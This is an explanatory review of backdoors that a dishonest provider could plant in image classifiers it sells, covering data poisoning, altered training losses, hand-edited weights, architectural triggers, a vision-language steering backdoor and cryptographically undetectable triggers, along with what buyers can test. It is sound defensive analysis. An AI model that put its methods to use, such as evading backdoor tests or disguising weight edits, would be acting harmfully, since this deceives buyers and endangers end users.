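# When the provider of an image classifier is the attacker: threat model, attacks and what a buyer can check

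## Who are the parties, and what does it mean for the provider to be the attacker?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "stop sign" for a photo of a road sign or "prohibited" for a picture that somebody is trying to post. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training a good one takes many labelled images, a lot of computing power and some expertise, so companies that need a classifier often get it from a company that already has one. The customer then relies on software it did not see being made. Since 2017, security researchers have studied what a dishonest supplier could hide in such a classifier and whether the customer could find or remove it. Governments are concerned too. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint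 guidance that New Zealand's cyber security agency published in March, lists models and third-party services among the parts of an AI supply chain that carry risk.

### How a classifier comes to be

The raw material is the *training data*, images that already carry correct labels. The *architecture* is the plan of the network: how many layers of arithmetic it has, how wide each layer is and how the layers connect. The *weights* are the numbers, often millions of them, that the plan leaves open. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, one of the two papers that started research on this kind of attack, write the work of a single layer as

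aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers coming out of the layer before (for the first layer, the pixels of the image), wᵢ and bᵢ are that layer's weights, and φ is a simple non-linear function that the network applies to each number in turn. The last layer produces *output scores*, one per label, which behave like probabilities. The label with the highest score is the answer.

Training searches for weights that minimize the gap between scores and correct labels, summed over all the training images. No other images enter the sum, so training doesn't directly constrain the network's output on an image unlike any of them. That output may be accidental, or someone may have arranged it by choosing the weights.

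The customer doesn't ask for the data and train the model itself, partly because of the cost and partly because the seller won't share the data. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that much of a deep-learning firm's intellectual property lies in its training data and procedure, so firms prefer to sell the finished model. The customer gets the weights, or the use of them, without a record of how they were produced.

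### The parties

The *provider* is the firm that trains the classifier, the *buyer* is the firm that builds it into a product, and the *end user* is whoever uses that product. A fourth party, the *accomplice*, is involved only when someone exploits a hidden flaw. The accomplice puts the image that triggers the flaw in front of the camera.

The accomplice may or may not be an end user. Suppose a phone app for selling second-hand goods uses a bought classifier to screen every photo for weapons and other banned items. The accomplice is an end user who edits a photo of a banned item before uploading it, so that the classifier misses it. In a car whose driving system includes a bought classifier for road signs, the end user is the driver, who is also the likely victim, and the accomplice is a stranger who has put a sticker on a stop sign.

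*Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) names four actors who might be dishonest in a product like this, alone or in combination: the cloud platform, the supplier of the model, the manufacturer of the device and the user. This gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible *threat models*, or statements of who attacks, with what aims and by what means. When the provider is the attacker, the supplier of the model is dishonest and the buyer is honest. The supplier can tamper with the training data, architecture and training settings, some of which a cloud platform has no access to.

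The attacker can be someone other than the provider's management. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about language models, describes a hypothetical employee who, acting alone, secretly adds bad examples to the training set and deletes them after training. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) considers a middleman who takes a model trained by an honest firm and edits its weights before passing it on. It makes little difference to the buyer's engineers which of these people carried out the attack.

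### Backdoors and how to score them

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that lets anyone who knows a secret change the classifier's output. The *trigger* is the pattern or small change in an image that activates it. In the road-sign example of Gu and colleagues, the classifier gets ordinary signs right but labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a particular sticker is on it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists as triggers faint patterns that cover the whole image, slight geometric warps and natural-looking attributes such as a pair of glasses.

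Researchers score a backdoor with two numbers:

- clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]
- attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = t]

In these formulas, f is the classifier, x is a test image, y is its true label, T(x) is the same image with the trigger added, and t is the label the attacker wants. The attacker needs high clean accuracy for the classifier to reach a product, and a high attack success rate for it to be useful to the accomplice.

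Published attack success rates are not always comparable. Abbasi and colleagues average over all test images, whereas Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, count only images whose true label is not t. With ten equally common labels, a perfect classifier with no backdoor has a success rate of 10% by the first method, because a tenth of the images have the true label t, and 0% by the second.

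*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a more ambitious definition, drawn from cryptography, in which a backdoor is a pair of procedures. The first, Backdoor, is a training procedure that produces a classifier and a *backdoor key*. The second, Activate, takes an input x and the key and returns an altered input x′ that lies within a fixed distance γ of x but gets a different label. The provider gives the buyer the classifier and keeps the key. When the trigger is a sticker, the only secret is its appearance, so anyone who sees it can copy it. A key can be harder to steal, since Activate may compute a new alteration for every image.

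### What the attacker wants, and what holds it back

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which is a sensible way to analyze a dishonest provider.

In a *targeted* attack, the provider chooses both when the classifier errs and which wrong label it gives. For example, it might label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, or a photo of a gun as harmless. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label, which would be enough for someone who only wants the car to look unreliable. The error can also be tied to one person. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) describes an access-control system that mistakes a stranger, Alice, for a registered user called Candy. Alice needs no sticker, because her own appearance triggers the error. Gu and colleagues define the trigger as any secret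 property of the input that the attacker chooses, so in principle it could also be the view of one particular junction.

A less obvious goal is to make the classifier useless rather than wrong. Some systems pair a classifier with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to the image could have changed the label. When the proof fails, the system uses a fallback, often a human. Lorenz and colleagues built backdoors that make the proof fail when the trigger is present. By poisoning 1% of the training data, they cut the share of predictions that the certifier could verify by up to 95 percentage points. In a photo-screening app that falls back on human moderators, such an attack would overload them.

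The trainer in *BadNets* may add mislabelled images to the training set, change the training settings or choose the weights by hand, but the backdoor has to fit inside an architecture the customer has fixed in advance. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) removes this restriction by letting the attacker control the whole training process and supply both the architecture and the weights. A firm that sells ready-made classifiers is normally in this position.

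The attacker knows far more than the defender, even under assumptions generous to the defender. Choudhary and colleagues assume a defender who has all the weights and ordinary images of the relevant kind, and who understands the general method of attack. This defender still doesn't know the trigger, the target label or the random numbers used to create this particular backdoor.

Two things restrain the provider. One is the buyer's acceptance test, which Gu and colleagues formalise. The buyer holds back a set of labelled images that the provider never sees, and accepts the classifier only if its accuracy on them reaches a target a*. The target may come from experience, a simpler model that the buyer trained in-house, or the contract. Because the buyer doesn't know how well an honestly trained classifier would have done, the target may be low enough for a less accurate, backdoored one to pass.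 If the honestly trained classifier would have scored 96%, the backdoored one scores 93% and the contract requires 90%, the buyer has no grounds to reject the backdoored one. The held-back images are also ordinary ones, so the test doesn't activate the backdoor unless the trigger appears in them by chance.

The other restraint on the provider is the risk of being blamed. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note that a provider may face consequences if anyone can detect the tampering, and so would want it to be undetectable. This applies both before the sale and after an accident. Since all classifiers occasionally misread a sign, a careful attacker has a reason to prefer a few targeted errors, which could pass for ordinary mistakes, to many.

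### Three ways to deliver a classifier

The buyer's options depend heavily on what access it receives. With *query access*, the buyer can only submit images and see the outputs. With *white-box access*, it can read the full architecture and all the weights.

| Delivery form | What the buyer can see | Can the provider change it after delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted classifier: runs on the provider's servers | Outputs only (query access) | Yes, at any moment, even for a single image |
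| Sealed copy: runs on the buyer's device, weights hidden | Outputs only (query access) | Through updates, which the buyer cannot read |
| Open copy: runs on the buyer's device, weights readable | Architecture and weights (white-box access) | No, unless the buyer installs a new version |

In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) use "white-box" more broadly, to include access to the training data and the training process. Even the buyer of an open copy usually lacks white-box access in this sense. They also find that defence papers commonly assume the defender has a set of trustworthy clean images. A buyer has such a set if it collected its own test photos, but not if it relies on the provider's test set.

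A provider that hosts the classifier hardly needs a backdoor in the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* lists what a dishonest host of a language model could do: run a cheaper model than the client thinks it is using, return stored answers, or deliberately alter individual answers. The host of an image classifier could do the same. The host of the photo-screening classifier, for example, could answer honestly throughout the acceptance test and start doing any of these things the week after.

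Sellers can have a legitimate reason to distribute sealed copies, since sealing is meant to stop customers from stealing the model. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers sellers who put classifiers into vehicles and hide the weights in protected hardware. *OFFLINE MODEL GUARD* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020) presents a version built for phone-type processors and runs a spoken-keyword recogniser on it; the design would suit an image classifier as well. The phone loads a small program into an enclave, a region of memory that the rest of the phone cannot read. The hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of that program and sends signed reports of it to the user and the vendor. The vendor sends the model only after this step, and encrypts it for that enclave and that version. The enclave needs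 a decryption key from the vendor to run the model, and the vendor can withhold the key, for example when a licence lapses.

The fingerprint covers the program that runs the model but not the model itself, which arrives afterwards. So the buyer can be confident that the right software is running, but knows nothing about the model it runs. The design also prevents the user from going back to an older version of the model, so the vendor chooses the version.

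A buyer with an open copy can read the weights, fine-tune them (train them further on its own images), or keep only the architecture and train every weight from scratch, as the most cautious customer in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* does. The provider has to build any attack into the copy before delivery, and the attack has to survive whatever the buyer does next.

### Attackers with less power

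Most well-known attacks on classifiers come from outsiders. An *adversarial example* is an image that somebody has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and it needs no backdoor. Gu and colleagues compare such examples to bugs in a model that nobody sabotaged. The outsider has to search for them. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who buys the same model of car as the victim's, tries perhaps 10,000 images on its classifier until one fools it, and then alters a road sign on the victim's route to match. This works only to the extent that the two cars' classifiers share the same weaknesses. In one test on German traffic signs, 6.5% of such attacks carried over between copies that the seller had trained separately, and 0.5% between copies with deliberately rewritten weights.

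A dishonest provider doesn't need to search for a weak spot, because it built one in. Zhang and colleagues propose giving each customer a different copy as a protection, but a dishonest provider could also use this practice to sell a backdoored copy to one carmaker and clean copies to everyone else, including anyone who reviews its products.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that only someone with the key can use, whereas anyone who finds an ordinary adversarial example can use it. A training method that rules out adversarial examples does not rule out a backdoor, because a malicious trainer can imitate the method's output. Checking that the provider ran the agreed training program is not enough either, since some backdoors need only maliciously chosen random numbers at the start. A backdoor can also work with a much smaller change to the input. For an input of d numbers, they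 put the size of a natural adversarial change at around √d and that of a backdoor change at around dᵉ, where e is a small positive number. For a modest colour photo, which has about 150,000 numbers, those sizes are about 387 and 3.3 if e = 0.1 and constants are ignored.

Another familiar attacker is an outsider who poisons part of a dataset and hopes that somebody trains on it. In *Checkerboard* (2026), the victim gathers training images from several outside sources. The attacker can alter a limited number of them but cannot control the architecture or the training procedure, and must leave the labels correct and the images looking normal. Choudhary and colleagues observe that poisoning affects a model only indirectly and can leave recognisable traces inside it. A provider can poison its own data, but it can also change the weights directly, which gives it far finer control.

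### Why a provider would want secret control

A provider may sabotage its own product for profit. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a provider called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on held-back applications, finds it accurate and starts using it. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor that makes the classifier approve any application after a tiny change, for instance in the last digits of the amount. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, telling paying customers which digits to change to get the loan. The bank's spot checks miss the backdoor because applications with exactly those digits almost never come up by chance.

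Snoogle has nothing against the bank in this story and wants the classifier to work well, because the service is worth something only while the bank keeps using the classifier. The provider of the photo-screening app could similarly sell a "photo-cleaning" service to people who sell guns. A steady stream of paying customers is harder to imagine for the car, though one customer who wanted to harm a particular person might pay a great deal. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention selling access to the hidden control for harmful use. *Trust-Based Cloud Machine Learning Model Selection For Industrial IoT* (2020) describes a simpler motive, in which the provider colludes with the client's business competitors and delivers a model that performs badly.

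How much a provider can earn from such a service depends on whether customers can resell the alteration. In one of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct, the alteration is the same for every input, so anyone who has seen a single image before and after can alter all the others without paying. Another of their backdoors uses digital signatures, and even a large collection of altered inputs does not help anyone make a new one, so the provider could charge for each use.

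## What can a provider change inside the classifier?

A provider controls the training images and their labels, the loss function, the finished weights, and the architecture. Changing any one of them is enough to plant a backdoor. These methods differ in how precisely the provider can control the errors, how much retraining the backdoor survives, and what the buyer would have to inspect to notice it.

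### Data and labels

The oldest method is to add examples of the backdoor to the training data. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added a trigger to the copies, gave them the label the attacker wanted, and trained the network on the enlarged set in the usual way. The network learned to assign that label to images with the trigger, in addition to learning the normal classification task.

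The customer fixes the classifier's architecture, which limits what the provider can add. A second network to detect the trigger, with a final layer to override the first network's answer when the trigger is found, would break that architecture and give the attack away, as Gu and colleagues explain in the 2019 journal version of the paper. So they tested whether a single network of normal size can both classify images and detect the trigger.

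In *outsourced training*, the customer sends its data and an architecture to a trainer and gets weights back. In *transfer learning*, the customer downloads a finished network and retrains part of it on its own images for a related task. The buyer of a ready-made classifier resembles the first customer if it uses the weights as delivered, and the second if it adapts them.

The first experiments used handwritten digits and a small network that reads 99.5% of them correctly when honestly trained. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images. In one version of the attack, the single pixel makes the network read one chosen digit as another, and Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs. The backdoored networks misread between 0.45% and 0.67% of ordinary digits, much like the honest one. On triggered images, they gave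 the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. In a harder version, the trigger makes the network read every digit as the next one up, and this worked on more than 99% of triggered images. A training set with 10% doctored images was enough.

The road-sign experiments used a larger system that finds signs in photos from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The training set had 8,612 American images. The triggers were pictures the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with these triggers as speed-limit signs, respectively. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor.

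Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell more than these averages show, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A buyer that measured accuracy on each type of sign separately, and knew roughly what accuracy to expect from an honestly trained network, might have become suspicious.

Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was the first physical demonstration of a backdoor attack on traffic signs, though one photograph is little evidence about a moving car. In a separate version, they trained the network to give a random wrong label to any sign with the yellow square. It correctly labelled only 1.3% of signs with the square, compared with 82.0% of the same signs for a network without the backdoor.

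For the transfer-learning scenario, they imagined a customer who downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The customer keeps the early layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and retrains the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images. The results were weaker:

| Network after retraining on Swedish signs | Ordinary signs correct | Signs with trigger correct |
|---|---|---|
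| From an honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From a backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From a backdoored network, trigger response amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived because part of it was in the layers that the customer kept. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last of these layers that responded only to the trigger, and the amplified version of the backdoor scales up the weights leading into them. This version produces the paper's headline result, a 25% drop in accuracy on triggered signs, and also lowers accuracy on ordinary signs by about four points. The attacker no longer controls the label, since the measured effect is a general loss of accuracy on triggered signs.

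BadNets also examined how carefully people downloaded pretrained networks. On the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular source at the time, 22 entries had no checksum, the short fingerprint that lets a user confirm that a file is the one the publisher posted. For one well-known model the checksum didn't match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. A checksum protects against someone who alters the file after it is posted, but not against a dishonest publisher, who can post the checksum of the backdoored file.

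Later researchers needed far fewer doctored images. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) compare ten data attacks by the smallest share of doctored images needed for an attack success rate above 90%. They put the BadNets method at 7%, the best earlier method at 0.05%, and their own at 0.01% or less. They argue that the boundaries between classes run through regions with few training images, so a few mislabelled ones can move a boundary a long way. They design a faint trigger that pushes any image into such a region, and label a few triggered images as the target class. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points on small photos in ten classes, but by up to 7.6 points on TinyImageNet, a harder collection. An acceptance test might well catch the larger drop.

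A provider that owns the whole dataset doesn't need to limit the number of doctored images unless somebody is going to inspect the data. Suppose an auditor looks at 1,000 random images out of 50,000 and can recognise a doctored one on sight. If 7% of the dataset is doctored, the sample should contain about 70 doctored images. At 0.01%, there are only five in the whole dataset, and the auditor has about a 90% chance of seeing none of them.

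### The training objective

Adding doctored images to the dataset means asking one training run to do two jobs, with the number of doctored images deciding how much the second job counts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, set up the two jobs explicitly. They leave the stored dataset alone and change the code that calculates the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small:

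loss = α₀ · (error on the real task) + α₁ · (error on the backdoor task) + α₂ · (evasion penalty)

For each batch of images, the altered code makes triggered copies, works out the label the attacker wants for each, and calculates the second term from these copies and labels. An optional third term penalises whatever a known backdoor test measures, so that the network learns to pass the test while it learns the backdoor.

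The α's are hard to choose because the two tasks require different answers for the same triggered image. If α₁ is too small, the network doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network does worse on the real task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use an existing method that adjusts the α's during training. For each term, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase that term fastest. It then chooses non-negative α's that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. A step against that combined gradient reduces all the terms at once, if such a step exists.

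The attack is called "blind" because the attacker slips code into somebody else's training software and never sees the data or the resulting model. A provider sees both, so it can try different values, look at the result and start again. These figures are therefore better read as a minimum for what a provider could do.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 classes, the attack made a network label any image with the trigger as "hen". It worked on 99% of images with each of three triggers: a nine-pixel pattern, a single pixel, and a toy robot that the training code represented as green and yellow rectangles. Accuracy on images without the trigger didn't change with the pattern, and fell from 69.1% to 68.9% with the single pixel and 68.7% with the toy.

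The method also allows backdoors that do more than force a single label. One network read two-digit numbers, as a bank might on cheques. With one trigger it gave the sum of the digits and with another the product, so that 73 became 10 or 21. Each backdoor worked about 95% of the time. Adjusting the balance between the loss terms during training gave better accuracy on all three tasks than keeping their weights (α) fixed, and better accuracy than training with any of the fixed shares of doctored images tested.

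Another network counted the faces in a photo, a fairly harmless task in a shop or lecture hall. When a particular pixel was dark, it instead output a code for which of four chosen people was in the picture. It identified them correctly 62% of the time, compared with 4% without the backdoor, while its face-counting accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%. A buyer could therefore unknowingly run covert surveillance of its own customers, and anyone able to darken the pixel and see the published counts could read the results.

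Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that code review would find this attack, since the extra terms appear in the source. But the provider keeps the training code, so the buyer can't review it.

### The weights

A provider can also edit the weights directly instead of training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin note that a single neuron with suitable weights can compute "and", "or" or "not", so anyone who sets weights by hand can build logic into a network. The difficulty is adding that logic to a working network without harming its performance.

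An attacker can find neurons that contribute little to the network's accuracy, strengthen their response to the trigger, and connect them to the label it wants. To protect these changes from later training, it can also shift the neurons so that they output roughly zero on ordinary images. Training changes a weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so training on ordinary images would then barely change the weights that carry these outputs.

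The tests covered handwritten digits, house numbers, small photos and faces. The attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points or less. For the larger networks, the attacker had to adjust both the trigger pattern and the network to suit each other. The edits took between a few minutes and an hour and needed 50 to 250 sample images, which could come from the internet. In one comparison, poisoning needed at least 1,000 doctored training images to do as well. The smaller data requirement matters most for a middleman, who has the model but not its training data.

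Researchers disagree about how long such a backdoor lasts. Hong and colleagues retrained their networks for five epochs (full passes through the data) and found that the backdoor still worked on at least 88% of triggered images. It worked on at least 81% after a defender removed little-used parts of the network, allowing accuracy on clean images to fall by up to five percentage points. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built their own version of the attack and found that the backdoor disappeared after one epoch of retraining.

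The two tests used different retraining images, which may explain this. Hong and colleagues retrained on the same kind of images as before, and the attacker had made the doctored neurons inactive on those. Bober-Irizar and colleagues switched from German to Belgian road signs, on which the neurons may not have stayed inactive. Their copy of the attack may also have been weaker than the original. A buyer can't safely assume that either result will hold for its own classifier.

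Hand edits can also work without a trigger. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) attack the kind of network that decides whether two photos show the same person, as when a phone app compares a selfie with a passport picture. Such a network turns each face into a list of numbers instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. In their case the list has 512 numbers, which define an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. If the angle between two arrows is below a threshold, the system declares a match. Photos of one person give a tight bundle of arrows, and the bundles of different people are nearly at right angles.

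To hide a person, the attacker averages that person's arrows to get a direction x, scaled to length 1, and removes this direction from everything the network produces:

v → v − (x · v) x

Here v is the arrow for any photo. For the hidden person, nearly everything that the photos had in common lay along x. Once that part is removed, only the small differences between photos remain. These point in all directions, so two pictures of the same person no longer match. The arrow for a typical other person loses only about 1/512 of its squared length. Because the step is linear, the attacker can fold it into the network's last weight matrix without changing anything else. The attacker needs some photos of the person but doesn't have to do any training.

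To make the system confuse two people, the attacker removes the direction that separates their average feature vectors, so that the averages coincide. The combined bundle of vectors is wider than either original, so Zehavi and colleagues also stretch the space along the shared direction to narrow the bundle.

They hid ten celebrities, one at a time. The altered networks failed to match two photos of the hidden person in 97.02% to 98.31% of cases, and accuracy on other people fell by no more than 0.1 points from 99.35%. With all ten hidden in the same network, accuracy was 98.87%. Merging was less reliable, succeeding 98.47% of the time for Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, and 94.82% on average for random pairs with the better of two networks. On a harder test set, where the system needs a stricter threshold, merging success averaged 77.48% for one network and 67.52% for the other. Hiding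 still worked more than 99% of the time on that set, so a strict threshold makes a buyer safer from impersonation but not from people who want to avoid being matched.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss this attack unless the chosen person is in the test set. A buyer with white-box access can check for it directly, because removing a direction leaves the last matrix with 511 independent directions instead of 512, which is very unlikely to happen in honest training. But Zehavi and colleagues also describe a version that passes this check. The matrix has more inputs than outputs, so some input directions are unused, and the attacker can replace the removed direction with one of these that carries no information about the chosen person.

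The edit changes only the last layer, which honest firms retrain most often, so a dishonest firm could describe the edit as an improvement for a particular market. Other weight edits can be even subtler. Some backdoors activate only when the buyer compresses or compiles the model for a phone, and cryptographers have designed others that are provably hard to find.

### The architecture

The backdoors described so far are all stored in the weights, so discarding the provider's weights and training new ones removes them. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* presents a backdoor that is built into the network's architecture and survives this retraining.

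Bober-Irizar and colleagues add a connection from the input image straight to a layer near the end of the network. The connection applies a calculation with no trainable weights. For each small patch of the image, it multiplies a measure of how much white the patch contains by a measure of how much black it contains. In ordinary images the result is close to zero almost everywhere, so the network behaves normally. A small black-and-white checkerboard in the corner makes the result large enough to outweigh the signals from the rest of the network.

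To survive training, the backdoor's calculation must not activate on ordinary images. The first design responded to white alone, so any white patch could activate it. When that happens often during training, the other weights can change to cancel its effect.

They tested three settings. In the first, the buyer uses the network as delivered. They trained networks for each attack 50 times on small photos in ten classes and kept the best result, as a real provider could:

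| Attack | Ordinary images correct | Images with trigger correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned data (the BadNets method) | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Altered architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Random guessing would give 10%. In this setting, the provider gains nothing by altering the architecture, since poisoned data work just as well and reduce accuracy less.

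In the second setting, the buyer fine-tunes a network for German road signs on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The poisoned-data backdoor faded gradually, the hand-edited one disappeared, and the architectural one remained. In the third, the buyer keeps only the architecture and trains it from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. This removed the other two backdoors, but the architectural one still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing. In one set of examples, the checkerboard made the network label every face as the actor Will Smith.

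So the backdoor survives retraining from scratch, but the provider can no longer choose which label the trigger produces, because it can't know what weights the buyer will end up with and the added signal affects all the labels alike. That may be enough to attack a car, where almost any misreading of a stop sign is dangerous. It would work poorly for someone who sells guns through the second-hand app, because the trigger could just as easily make the classifier label any photo containing it "prohibited", and the seller would have to upload a few photos to find out. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that a design which treats the outputs unequally, or uses several triggers, might let the attacker choose the label again, but they didn't build one.

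### Would the buyer see it in the network graph?

The buyer of an open copy can read the *network graph*, the description of which layers feed into which. Bober-Irizar and colleagues think inspecting it is a good defence against their backdoor. The backdoor needs a path from input to output with no trainable weights, because training could adjust such weights to block the signal. A buyer can refuse any architecture that has such a path. The buyer can also look for odd components, by eye or with software that calculates the range of values each component can produce.

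An extra connection is easiest to spot in a simple graph. Some firms let a program search for the architecture, and the results are often so irregular that an extra connection wouldn't stand out. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried to get such a program to find a backdoored architecture on its own. It found only weak backdoors, and retraining removed nearly all of them, so for now a person has to design the backdoor.

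*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of this line of work, is less optimistic about defences. Cutting out little-used parts of a network can disable a backdoor that runs along a single path, but not one that the attacker has spread over several. The survey also describes how a doctored architecture can leak or alter one user's results for another's benefit when a system processes their images in the same batch, as systems often do. A backdoor in the data or weights of an ordinary classifier couldn't do this, because such a network handles each image in a batch separately.

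Later work on this question concerns a different type of model. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, study models that take both images and text. They add a few lines of code that look for a secret word in the text and, if it is there, add a fixed list of numbers s to the signals inside one layer:

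new signal = old signal + s · T

T is 1 if the secret word is present and 0 otherwise, so the model is unchanged when the word is absent. The value of s is the difference between the model's average signals on two sets of prompts, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. The lines look like ordinary settings in the code.

Briglia and colleagues expect a buyer to have trouble spotting an architectural backdoor by reading the code. They cite earlier studies that found such backdoors hard to detect even in simpler networks, and argue that detection is harder still in models with many connected parts. They propose auditing the model's code and internal signals as well as its weights.

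Their attack also restores the provider's choice of outcome, because s pushes the model towards a particular behaviour. That control probably wouldn't survive complete retraining. The values in s are meaningful only for the weights they came from, so if a buyer trained the architecture from scratch, s would still disturb the model but would no longer push it towards a particular behaviour. Neither attack both lets the provider choose the label and survives complete retraining.

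The table lists what a buyer would need in order to notice the provider using each power. The success figures come from different tasks and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Power used | Example | Access the buyer needs to notice it | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Gu and colleagues | The training images, which a buyer rarely gets | 90–94% of stop signs with a sticker read as speed-limit signs |
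| Training objective | Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | The training code, which a buyer rarely gets | 99% on ImageNet; 62% for covert face recognition |
| Weights, with a trigger | *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | White-box access, with no general test that is sure to work | 96% or more |
| Weights, for chosen people | Zehavi and colleagues | Query access and photos of the right person, or white-box access if the attacker hasn't disguised the edit | 97% or more for hiding a person; 68–98% for merging two |
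| Architecture | *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* | White-box access to the network graph, and a reader who recognises the extra path | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing, even after retraining from scratch |

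## What can a buyer learn by testing the classifier on images?

The buyer of a hosted classifier or a sealed copy can only query it, most simply by running the acceptance test on held-back images.

### What a clean acceptance test rules out

Suppose the buyer of a road-sign classifier worries about one failure in particular, a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign. Let p be the share of stop signs on which this happens. If the buyer tests n independently chosen stop signs, the chance of seeing no such failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the buyer can rule out with 95% confidence every p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The borderline value comes from

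(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the classifier is tested on 10,000 stop signs without a failure, its failure rate on stop signs is probably below 3 in 10,000. The test gives little information about much rarer failures. A failure that affects 1 stop sign in 100,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in the test. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, the buyer would need to test three million labelled stop signs without a failure.

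The calculation assumes that the images are independent, so the buyer can't count each frame of a dashcam video as a separate test image, because neighbouring frames show the same sign. It also assumes that the test images come from the same source as the images the classifier will classify in use. That assumption fails when the provider is malicious, because the accomplice chooses what to put in front of the camera. If a sticker triggers the failure, p can be zero on ordinary signs while the accomplice still succeeds every time.

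Ordinary mistakes make an attack harder to detect. A classifier with 96% accuracy gets about 400 of 10,000 test images wrong, so a few triggered images among them wouldn't stand out.

### A backdoor that chance won't find

A sticker might turn up in the test images by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simple backdoor that lets the provider make accidental triggering as unlikely as it wants. The backdoor uses a *checksum*, a short string of bits calculated from a longer string of data.

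The provider divides the numbers that make up an image into, say, 32 groups and picks a secret string of 32 bits. An extra component in the classifier calculates one bit from each group, such as whether its sum is odd or even. If all 32 bits match the secret string, the component replaces the classifier's answer with one the provider has chosen. Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged.

Each bit of an ordinary image matches with probability ½, so all 32 match with probability 2⁻³², or in about one image in 4.3 billion. But anyone who knows the secret can make any image match by changing at most one number in each group, plus one more to select the answer. In a colour photo of about 150,000 numbers, this means changing at most 33 of them by one brightness level out of 256, which nobody would see.

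By the same arithmetic, a buyer would need to test about 13 billion random images for a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor at least once. At 1,000 images a second, that would take five months, and the buyer would also need the correct label for every image to notice the error. A buyer with a sealed copy might manage this. With a 64-bit string, the same search would take more than a billion years, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest strings of around 2,048 bits.

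One weakness of the checksum, for the provider, is that anyone who collects enough triggered images can work out the secret and make more. If a provider sold "photo-cleaning" to gun sellers, others would soon sell the same service.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this problem with a *digital signature scheme*, the technology that lets a phone check that an update really comes from its manufacturer. A scheme consists of three procedures:

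- Gen produces two keys, a private signing key and a public verification key.
- Sign takes a message and the signing key and produces a signature, which is a string of bits.
- Verify takes a message, a signature and the verification key, and either accepts or rejects the signature.

The scheme is secure if an attacker with a feasible amount of computing time has only a negligible chance of forging a new valid pair of message and signature, even if she has the verification key and has seen signatures on many messages of her choice.

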